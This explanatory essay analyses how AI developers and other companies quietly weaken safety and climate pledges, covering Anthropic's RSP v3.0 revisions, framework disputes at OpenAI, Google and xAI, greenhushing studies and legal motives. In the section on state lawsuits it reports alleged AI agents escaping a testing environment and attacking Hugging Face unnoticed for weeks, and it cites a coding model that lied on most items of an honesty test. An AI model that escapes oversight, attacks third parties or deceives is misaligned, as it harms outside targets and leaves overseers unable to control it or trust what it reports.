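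In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. In their account, Anthropic started from strong safeguards under the old policy and could lower them if its competitors' were weaker. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

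Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The Roadmap sets out its safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

Anthropic withdrew the commitment openly, announcing the new version and explaining it at length. But the official announcement doesn't contain the word "pause", and the changelog entry only links to that announcement. The plainest accounts came from company officials who spoke to TIME and from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and called the move away from pausing the biggest change in version 3.0.

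### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic (2026) argued that the RSP had partly worked. The company said the policy had led it to develop better filters for dangerous biology requests, and that ASL-3 had proved manageable. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that the idea had influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, American politics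 had turned away from regulation and toward competitiveness.

Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Weaker definitions would also have made for a much quieter retreat, because the commitment to pause could have stayed in the text.

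Anthropic argues mainly that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that the new policy was not a U-turn.

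Karnofsky added that the old rules had distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. In a passage that The Midas Project quotes, he said they created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the rewrite, he noted that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

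Karnofsky identified a real weakness in the old policy, which penalised Anthropic for discovering that a model was dangerous. But the pressure to judge models safe was so strong because Anthropic judged its own. Having an outside body judge them would have relieved much of that pressure without removing the commitment. Version 3.0 moves only slightly in this direction, by requiring outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

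### The critics' objections

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gave Anthropic credit for officially breaking its commitments in advance. He argued that this showed "higher integrity than silently breaking them later", and was especially better than silently changing the policy just before a release. He still thought that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that it should lose trust as a result even if the decision was right.

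Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, similarly called the old policy "obviously unworkable" but wanted Anthropic held accountable for publishing it. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. Thomas considered version 3.0 an improvement but conceded that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more "ironclad" than they were. Thomas wrote that this showed "pretty poor judgement" and deserved criticism.

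Thomas also revealed that Anthropic staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, thirteen months before the public saw it. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), published during those months, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Companies often discuss changes they never make, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved this one only "very recently". But outsiders kept relying on the commitment for a year after people inside Anthropic had begun to consider dropping it.

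The critics also doubted that goals would work as well as commitments. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the policy as a set of hard commitments, but Mowshowitz replied that public anger over a broken commitment was the only thing enforcing it. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold was supposed to set off an alarm. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting one off.

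Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and they doubted that admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would cause as much alarm. They changed their minds as they studied the new version. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they judged it better to be honest about that than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

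Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Version 3.0 mainly corrected a misleading document if Anthropic would never have done so, but it removed an important public protection if there was a reasonable chance of a pause. The policy's history favours the view that Anthropic would not have paused, because it widened the exception for competitors in 2024 and narrowed the security standard in 2025, each time before the stricter rule could force it to stop.

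### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its AI safety framework four times in less than five months and described each revision in the changelog. In version 3.1, from 2 April 2026, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when the policy didn't require a pause. Anthropic acknowledged that it had always been free to pause, so the added sentence commits the company to very little.

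Version 3.2, from 29 April, was stricter. It allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help hold the company accountable, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This wording doesn't make clear whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach, but Anthropic also published a redline showing the changes.

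The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research matters most, because it largely determines which models count as highly capable. Anthropic's promises to delay a model and the required outside reviews apply only to those models. Version 3.0 defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that AI's overall capabilities must advance twice as fast, and that making researchers twice as productive would not be enough.

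In version 3.4, from 8 July, Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools kept it at its old rate, AI would be doubling the pace, yet the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend is not. This is reasonable, but both edits appear to make the threshold harder to reach.

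An earlier change to the same part of the policy was conveniently timed. The old policy had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic had already done some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6. But version 3.0 no longer required the company to argue that it had reduced such risks to an acceptable level.

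Version 3.4 also stopped promising the full Risk Reports to all Anthropic staff with regular security clearance. Version 3.0 had made that promise partly so that employees could object if the company removed too much from the public version. Anthropic now promises the full reports to at least 200 employees and a minimally edited version to the rest, citing highly sensitive information and the company's growth. The same update requires Anthropic to disclose publicly, in general terms, when it has removed something.

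### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added its own exception based on competitors' actions when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so making one quietly would breach the framework.

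The same update removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks under the framework. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not release a model whose persuasive abilities posed a high enough risk. It now deals with persuasion through other rules, such as restrictions on using its products for political campaigning. These rules may prevent some misuse after a model is released, but they don't stop OpenAI from releasing it.

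The Future of Life Institute found in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", some of them citing competitors. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and survey responses from five of the companies, including these four. The reviewers called the retreats a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

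The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats on pausing, while its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta concerned other matters. None of the institute's 37 indicators is specifically about pausing, so the grades don't show how far each company retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This could affect the grades, but anyone can verify the finding about Anthropic by comparing versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The finding doesn't distinguish open changes from quiet ones.

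A framework can lose its most important promise and still improve in other ways. The institute credited Google DeepMind with expanding its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Manipulation is close to the danger that OpenAI had dropped. Meta described its risks in more detail, and its overall rank rose from sixth to fourth.

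The four companies that had retreated also got the four highest grades for their safety frameworks, from B- for Anthropic to C- for Meta. DeepSeek and Mistral, which the institute urged to publish a full framework, got an F. Counting retreats alone would make the least committed developers look the most reliable, because a company that never promised to pause can't withdraw that promise.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each attached heavy conditions, requiring several well-resourced companies, including some in China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, although Anthropic had done so in 2023.

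### Disputes over frameworks that did not change

A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can also ignore it without changing the text. The Midas Project accuses three companies of doing this. In each case, outsiders could compare the company's conduct with the wording it had published.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that classification. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

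OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguards depend on an ability it couldn't reliably measure, so the framework would be of little use in deciding when they are needed.

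The dispute with Google began on 12 February, when the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson, asked whether Google had published any, said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further evaluations and that they showed the update was safe.

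Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with separate safety documentation. The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong. Some of the higher score may also have come from the extra time Deep Think spends on a problem, but Google's promise applied to any material increase in performance. If Google ran the further evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to test the model while leaving the public unable to check.

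The clearest case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because its framework set a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI defended the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project replied that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs code with little supervision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

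When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, it reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the original. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and in another case its testers had not used some basic methods for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk. The new version extended the testing interval to six months because Anthropic had found that frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests. Anthropic was open about the change, but the episode also shows how a breach can lead to a weaker rule.

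Outsiders can challenge a company more easily when it breaches its safety framework than when it rewrites it. Anyone can still hold xAI to its 50% limit, whereas Anthropic can now continue in a close race without breaking its policy. But if there is a dispute about what a framework means, nobody has the authority to settle it before the company releases the model.

### Where Anthropic showed restraint

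Anthropic has also followed its framework even when this was difficult, and in at least one case it was more cautious than it had promised to be. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them because it couldn't rule out the danger, as its policy required. The narrower security standard made this easier, but the filters against biological weapons were new, and Anthropic has continued to improve them.

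In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic later released a successor to the public with added safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had removed references to cyberattacks, which the previous version had listed as a danger under assessment. Anthropic therefore restricted a model because of a danger its framework no longer covered, so edits to the framework are an imperfect guide to what the company will do.

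## What a company gains and what others lose by a quiet retreat

Air New Zealand and Tractor Supply said plainly that they were giving up climate targets, but most of the companies described so far were vaguer or said nothing. One explanation is that silence benefits a company, because it gains by announcing a pledge, loses little by failing to keep it, and incurs most of that loss by admitting the failure. For climate targets, there is some evidence for each of these premises, although the evidence for the last is thin.

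### The reward for announcing a target

Jiang and colleagues studied what happened after companies announced their 2020 emission targets. MSCI and Asset4, which rate environmental performance, gave the companies significantly better scores, and the long-term tone of news about their environmental record also improved. Share prices did not react measurably.

*Corporate Green Pledges* (Bauer, Huber and colleagues, 2024) found that share prices rose when American companies pledged to cut their emissions. The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to search 44,605 environmental news items from 2005 to 2023 for clear, new commitments to cut direct emissions significantly. On the day of the announcement, a company's share price rose by an average of 0.14% to 0.31%, depending on the method, and first pledges had the larger effect. For a company worth $50 billion, the gain would be $70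 million to $155 million. Part of it may reflect attention, since other environmental news also raised share prices, by 0.06% to 0.11%.

The two results are compatible. Jiang and colleagues could test the share prices of only 90 companies, while Bauer and colleagues had more than 8,000 announcements. In Bauer and colleagues' data, the daily return on an American share has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. For the average three-day return of 90 companies, that gives a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way, which is too wide to detect a rise of 0.3%.

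When Bauer and colleagues split companies by size and by total emissions, only the largest companies and the heaviest emitters showed a significant rise. Investors therefore seem to reward pledges most at the companies where a later retreat would matter most for the climate.

### The penalty for missing it

Jiang and colleagues compared the 88 companies that missed their targets with those that met them. The companies that missed saw no significant fall in share prices, environmental scores or the tone of news coverage, and no increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. The study tested four possible explanations: investors already knew about the slow progress, the missed targets were unusually ambitious, people made allowances for the pandemic, or emissions mattered little in the industries concerned. None of these explained the result. However, companies that missed *unambitious*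 targets did receive lower environmental scores from MSCI.

This study would probably have missed a share-price penalty the size of the reward that Bauer and colleagues measured. With 88 companies, the margin of error is again about one percentage point, though it may be somewhat less because these were mostly large companies, whose shares move less than average. The comparison between reward and penalty is firmer for environmental scores, because the same agencies' scores rose detectably after an announcement and did not fall detectably after a miss.

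The few penalties Jiang and colleagues saw fell on companies that had admitted failure. Newspaper headlines reported that Kraft Heinz and FedEx had missed their targets. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2%, relative to what the market's movements would have predicted. Shareholders at both companies also submitted environmental proposals the next year. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may "end up punishing failed firms that are forthright" more than those that hide a miss.

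The two falls are weak evidence for that worry. A share with a daily standard deviation of three percentage points typically moves about 10% over twelve trading days by chance. Even if Kraft Heinz and FedEx were half as volatile, falls of 4% and 6% would be unremarkable, and the articles may not have caused them.

The three companies whose missed commitments made the news had all admitted the miss plainly in their sustainability reports. None of the 72 companies that missed their commitments without such an admission got any coverage.

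### A break-even calculation

With a small model, we can work out when a company that cares only about bad publicity should keep quiet. Of the 26 companies that acknowledged a miss in their sustainability reports, whether plainly or not, three (11.5%) drew coverage. If coverage does a company one unit of harm, an admission does it 0.115 units of harm on average.

Now suppose a company loses three units if it is caught hiding a retreat, because the story then includes a cover-up. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the company loses 3*p* units on average by staying silent. Silence is the smaller loss as long as 3*p* is less than 0.115, meaning outsiders notice fewer than about 4% of quiet retreats.

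Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the 320 disappeared targets. The chance of discovery may not be zero, but this result would be unlikely if it were above about 0.9%. At 0.9%, getting caught would have to harm a company about 12 times as much as an admission before honesty became the better choice. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the harm from getting caught.

| Cost of getting caught, relative to coverage of an admission | Silence pays if outsiders notice fewer than | Equivalent number of discoveries among 320 |
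|---|---|---|
| The same | 11.5% | 37 |
| 3 times | 3.8% | 12 |
| 10 times | 1.2% | 4 |
| 30 times | 0.4% | 1 |

The factor of three is a guess, and the 11.5% comes from three cases. The true share of admissions that draw coverage could plausibly be from 2% to 30%, which would put the break-even point for a factor of three between about 1% and 10%. The researchers' keyword search may also have missed some stories about dropped targets, but it would have had to miss about a dozen to reverse the result.

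A more serious problem is that the three companies in the news were all large. If a company the size of FedEx has, say, a 50% chance of coverage when it admits a miss, it benefits from silence unless outsiders notice at least about 17% of quiet retreats. A large company has more to gain from silence than a small one, but reporters and analysts also watch it more closely, so it is more likely to get caught. For a little-known manufacturer, the chance of coverage and the chance of getting caught may both be close to zero. It gains almost nothing by hiding a miss, and its silence may come more from indifference than from calculation.

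The model also assumes that all 320 disappearances were something to hide, though some of the companies had replaced their target with a stricter one. It leaves out lawsuits and the possibility that honesty makes a company's next pledge more believable.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for AI developers. Outsiders noticed when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic removed prominent pledges, in some cases within days. Nobody knows how many smaller edits they missed, but for a well-known page the chance of discovery must be far above 4%. If the companies made this kind of calculation, they presumably expected exposure to do them little harm. OpenAI and Google later sought the military work that their old wording had restricted or discouraged.

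### Legal and political motives

A public promise can also become evidence in court. In June 2024 Canada amended its Competition Act to require companies to back claims about the environmental benefits of their business with adequate evidence. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers that had advertised a plan to reach net zero, then removed nearly everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new law.

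The European Union has also tightened its consumer rules. Since September 2026, companies there have had to demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance before making generic claims such as "sustainable" (Seldon, 2026, *In 2023, I wrote that the greatest threat to the climate was activists*).

A company can comply with such rules by gathering proof or by deleting the claim, and deleting is usually cheaper. When claims disappear from a company's website, outsiders can therefore conclude only that the company did not want to defend them. They can't tell whether the claims were false or whether the work continues.

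In the United States, companies also face legal risk from opponents of climate action. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings and membership of climate alliances to hold down coal production. In a case like this, a public climate commitment can serve as evidence of coordination between competitors. Companies may face this kind of lawsuit if they keep their climate promises and a greenwashing claim if they break them, and saying less reduces both risks.

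The American campaign gives companies a reason to leave alliances, because a company that pursues the same target alone is harder to accuse of conspiracy. This is consistent with banks leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and saying they would continue independently, although a bank that wanted to stop pursuing its target would say the same.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

American states have begun to use consumer protection law against AI companies' statements about safety. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Most of the complaints concern harm to teenagers and other vulnerable users of ChatGPT. But the states also argue that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's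 *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

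California followed in November, Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state's case centres on an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", but that it missed or ignored signs of the escape for weeks and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

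OpenAI can contest these allegations, and they concern safety claims, not withdrawn pledges. But they could change what AI developers are willing to promise. A company that never claimed constant oversight can't have lied about it, so a cautious lawyer might advise replacing "we monitor every test" with "we aim to monitor our tests", or removing the sentence. If developers respond this way, the lawsuits will weaken their language just as greenwashing rules seem to have weakened the language of banks.

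But saying nothing would not protect OpenAI against every claim in these lawsuits. The eight states also accuse it of failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida made a similar charge in June, in the first such lawsuit by a state. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "concealing serious risks" and suppressing internal warnings. California's claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance depends mainly on the company's conduct rather than its public statements.

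If courts accept these arguments, developers will have reason to make fewer reassuring claims and to disclose more about known dangers. Their statements would be more accurate, but the public would have fewer promises to hold them to. If only the deception claims succeed, developers will have more reason to stay silent. The Canadian law applied to what companies claimed, so an oil company could escape it by clearing its website. Removing claims would not as easily protect an AI developer accused of hiding a danger.

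The amounts at stake could also be much larger than the publicity costs in the break-even model. Fortune reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on its social media platforms. The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. A developer that expects demands on that scale will give more weight to its lawyers' advice than to the risk of a critical article.

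### Lost lessons and weaker peer pressure

South Pole argues that when companies go quiet about their climate work, others learn less from it and feel less pressure to match it. The first claim has some support. FedEx cited the limited supply of sustainable aviation fuel when it explained why its emission goals were hard to reach, and Jiang and colleagues point out that several news and industry articles then discussed the problem. A competitor planning its own target could use that information, but nobody learned anything comparable from the 320 targets that disappeared.

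Hiding outcomes can also encourage weaker pledges. If outsiders can't tell which companies met their targets, a company that doesn't intend to cut emissions can get the same praise as one that does. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and suggest that these companies had noticed how little accountability there was. But the keenest companies usually move first, so late adopters would probably have had worse records even with more accountability.

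Seldon, who runs a venture capital fund that invests in climate companies, argues that silence reduces investment. Good environmental performance can win customers only if they hear about it, so a company that is afraid to talk about a greener product has less reason to develop one. Seldon's example is Endera, an American bus maker in which the fund has invested. Activists might accuse it of greenwashing if it advertised its electric models while still selling petrol ones.

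The mechanism is plausible, but Seldon offers no figures on lost investment and has a financial interest in companies like Endera being able to promote themselves. In South Pole's surveys, the group of companies that was cutting communication most was also raising its climate budgets most. A company that stops investing has changed its conduct, so it is no longer greenhushing in the sense used here.

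A quiet retreat causes these losses, but it also reduces the number of misleading claims. Nobody is worse off when a company like Danone stops calling bottled water carbon neutral. A more radical objection is that most pledges never affected what companies did, in which case little is lost when they disappear.

### Whether climate pledges reduce emissions

Two recent studies bear on that objection and reach different results. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) examined long-term net zero pledges, most of them for 2050, at large companies that operate mainly in high-emission industries. Of the 1,972 companies with available data, 70 had such a pledge in 2019 and 1,236 did in 2024.

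Companies that pledge may already differ from those that don't, so Dietz and Hastreiter matched each company that had pledged with one that had not yet done so but was similar in size, emissions, climate management, region and industry. They compared how the two groups' emissions changed. After two or three years, the companies with pledges generally had slightly lower emissions than the others, but the estimates were so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero.

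Dietz and Hastreiter also looked at 13 management practices. Companies with pledges did not pull ahead on basic ones, such as publishing a climate policy, largely because the other companies were catching up. They did make more progress on demanding ones, such as planning for different climate scenarios or setting an internal price on carbon. These improvements often began in the year before the announcement, so the pledge may have formalised a change already under way. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that net zero pledges are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative".

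Bauer and colleagues found larger differences. In their main results, American companies' emissions were 6% lower one year after a first pledge and 15% lower after five years, compared with companies that had made no pledge. (Their introduction gives the five-year figure as about 12%.) The five-year difference ranged from 4% to 20% with other statistical methods.

Differences in method could explain the gap between the studies. Bauer and colleagues counted only clear commitments to cut a company's direct emissions, which probably excluded many vague promises, and they followed companies for longer. Dietz and Hastreiter included emissions from suppliers, which a company controls less. They also matched companies on the quality of their climate management, which partly accounts for companies that would have improved anyway.

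Bauer and colleagues stress that their estimate is not causal. A company may have planned its cuts for years and announced them only at the end. It may also have lowered its emissions by selling a dirty business to someone else, which does nothing for the climate.

Together, the studies suggest that pledges predict lower emissions better than they cause them. If so, deleting a pledge won't necessarily raise a company's emissions. The companies whose 2020 targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But outsiders lose a useful forecast or keep relying on one that no longer holds. An investor who paid more for a company's shares because of its pledge has no reason to value them differently if the company drops the pledge silently.

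Neither study followed companies that withdrew a pledge, and withdrawing one may not simply reverse the effects of making it. A steelmaker, for example, may delete its 2030 target because it has cancelled the furnace it needed to meet that target. The deletion does not cause the extra emissions, but announcing it would have warned investors, customers and governments to expect them. The value of that warning depends on what they could have done with it. A customer could have looked for another supplier, and a government could have stopped counting on the cuts in its own plans.

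### AI pledges that depend on competitors

Silence does a different kind of damage when companies' promises depend on what competitors do. An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's two remaining promises to delay highly capable models, illustrates the problem.

The first promise covers the case where Anthropic is in the lead, and it requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second covers the case where its competitors are all careful, and it requires "strong evidence" that each of them can make a strong case for safety. Under a third commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that is clearly better than its own and no more costly to adopt. It will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

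All three require evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits in the appendix that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether the situation applies, and will have to use its judgement. Competitors have reasons to keep much of this information private, such as how they protect their model weights and when their next model will be ready.

The second promise is especially fragile because it depends on all competitors at once. Suppose four competitors are building highly capable models, all four are careful, and each has an independent 80% chance of proving it to outsiders. The probability that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In most cases, then, Anthropic would have no duty to delay under this promise, even though every competitor was careful. If one of the four publishes nothing, the probability falls to zero.

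How much secrecy matters depends on how a company words its condition. As Williams and Freund noted, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could loosen if a competitor was lax, and version 3.0 reversed this for the most capable models. OpenAI's exception of April 2025 follows Anthropic's older approach. The table compares the two approaches but omits the case where Anthropic has a clear lead.

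| What is known about competitors | Strict unless a competitor is lax | Delay only if all competitors are strict |
|---|---|---|
| All have strong safeguards | Safeguards stay in place | The company must match them or delay |
| One lacks strong safeguards | The company may relax its own | No duty to delay |
| Nobody can tell | Safeguards stay in place | No duty to delay |

The approaches differ only in the last row, which is probably the most common situation. A company that strictly followed the older wording would have needed evidence that a competitor was careless before lowering its safeguards, whereas the newer wording requires it to wait only if it has evidence that every competitor is being careful. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, so the problem concerns the additional measures that more capable models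 would require.

Under the newer wording, the company also has little reason to look hard for evidence, since finding it could mean delaying a valuable model. Competitors might have a reason to supply that evidence, because a developer that proves its own safety could help trigger a rival's duty to slow down. But under the second promise, this works only if all the other competitors do the same, so a single secretive company can make the effort pointless.

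A quiet retreat can do harm under either approach. Suppose one developer has convinced the others that it tests its models thoroughly, then quietly stops doing so. The others may keep delaying their own models to match a standard it has abandoned. Once they find out, they will probably trust such assurances less, making it harder for even an honest developer to meet the condition.

Climate pledges with conditions have less of this problem. When Constellation Energy made its target "subject to policy support", anyone could look up the government's policy. A company that cuts its emissions helps the climate whether or not its competitors know. An AI developer that is careful but doesn't say so makes its own models safer, but a competitor with a conditional pledge can carry on as if that developer were reckless.

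## How outsiders detect a quiet retreat

A quiet retreat benefits a company only until outsiders notice it. To notice it, they need a pledge with specific wording, a dated copy of the original text, a stable place to find the current version, and someone willing to compare the two. These are enough to show that the text changed, but showing that the company's conduct also changed requires a measure that doesn't depend on what the company writes.

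### What an outsider needs

Outsiders can show that a company has abandoned a promise only if the wording is specific enough to establish what the promise required. Nine days after the February 2025 deadline for the Seoul commitments, The Midas Project (2025) published grades for the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promise. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project could judge them so soon because they had promised a particular kind of document by a particular date. But it also judged the risk thresholds to be vague at every company. A developer can apply a vague threshold more loosely each year without changing the text, so comparing versions of the document won't reveal the retreat.

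Outsiders who compare versions of a document to find deletions need to start from an early enough version. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that OpenAI added the word "safely" to its tax returns only in 2022, so Fortune was mistaken that every return before the one for 2024 contained it. Fortune was still right in substance, because the 2024 return is the first that doesn't mention safety in any form. Willison also found that in 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly. A reader who started from the 2023 return would have missed that deletion.

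Outsiders can easily compare OpenAI's tax returns over time because it had to answer the same question every year and could not overwrite an old answer. Web pages are harder to compare because the company can move them, merge them, or change their text between visits.

Even when a text is stable and public, outsiders can't detect a retreat unless someone reads it. OpenAI didn't need to hide the edit Ebrahim noticed, because hardly anyone reads a nonprofit's tax return to check one sentence.

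Outsiders can measure the conduct of American power plants unusually well because many large ones must report their emissions to the federal government. Aldy and colleagues used emissions data for individual generating units to check the promises of Xcel Energy, an electric utility, without relying on the company's own account of its progress. Xcel had pledged to cut its emissions intensity by 7% between 2004 and 2012, and later to cut its total emissions to 23% below the 2005 level by 2017. It missed both targets, and in 2018 it promised an 80% cut by 2030.

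### From a saved page to a finding

Outsiders first need a saved copy of the page, ideally made before anyone suspects a change. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, runs the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Internet Archive's *Privacy policy for Wayback Machine Official* describes a browser extension with a button that saves the current page and a setting that automatically saves pages the archive doesn't yet have. An archived copy is better evidence than a screenshot because a third party records the date and anyone can open it. Screenshots, such as those The Decoder published of OpenAI's usage policies, are still useful when nothing better exists.

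Reporters covering Google's AI principles, for example, used archived copies to check the old wording. Maruf's CNN report, *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance*, relied on a Wayback Machine copy. VICE's *Google Abandoned Its Pledge to Never Use AI for Deadly Weapons* gives the date of the copy it used, 30 January 2025, and sets out the old and new text.

The old page listed four kinds of technology that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, anything likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violated international law and human rights. The new page has no such list, but the phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" appears on both pages. In the old text it described work that Google would refuse, while in the new text it describes what Google's oversight should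 aim for. Comparing whole sentences reveals this change, whereas someone who only searched the new page for "human rights" might conclude that the promise had survived.

The old section also warned that "this list may evolve" as Google gained experience. A careful comparison should record such reservations too, because Google never promised to keep the list unchanged.

An outsider can then date the edit to the period between the last copy with the text and the first observation without it. For Google's pledge, the last copy cited is from 30 January. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025), published at 21:00 UTC on 4 February, reported that the text was no longer visible. Google therefore made the edit at some point in a period of less than six days.

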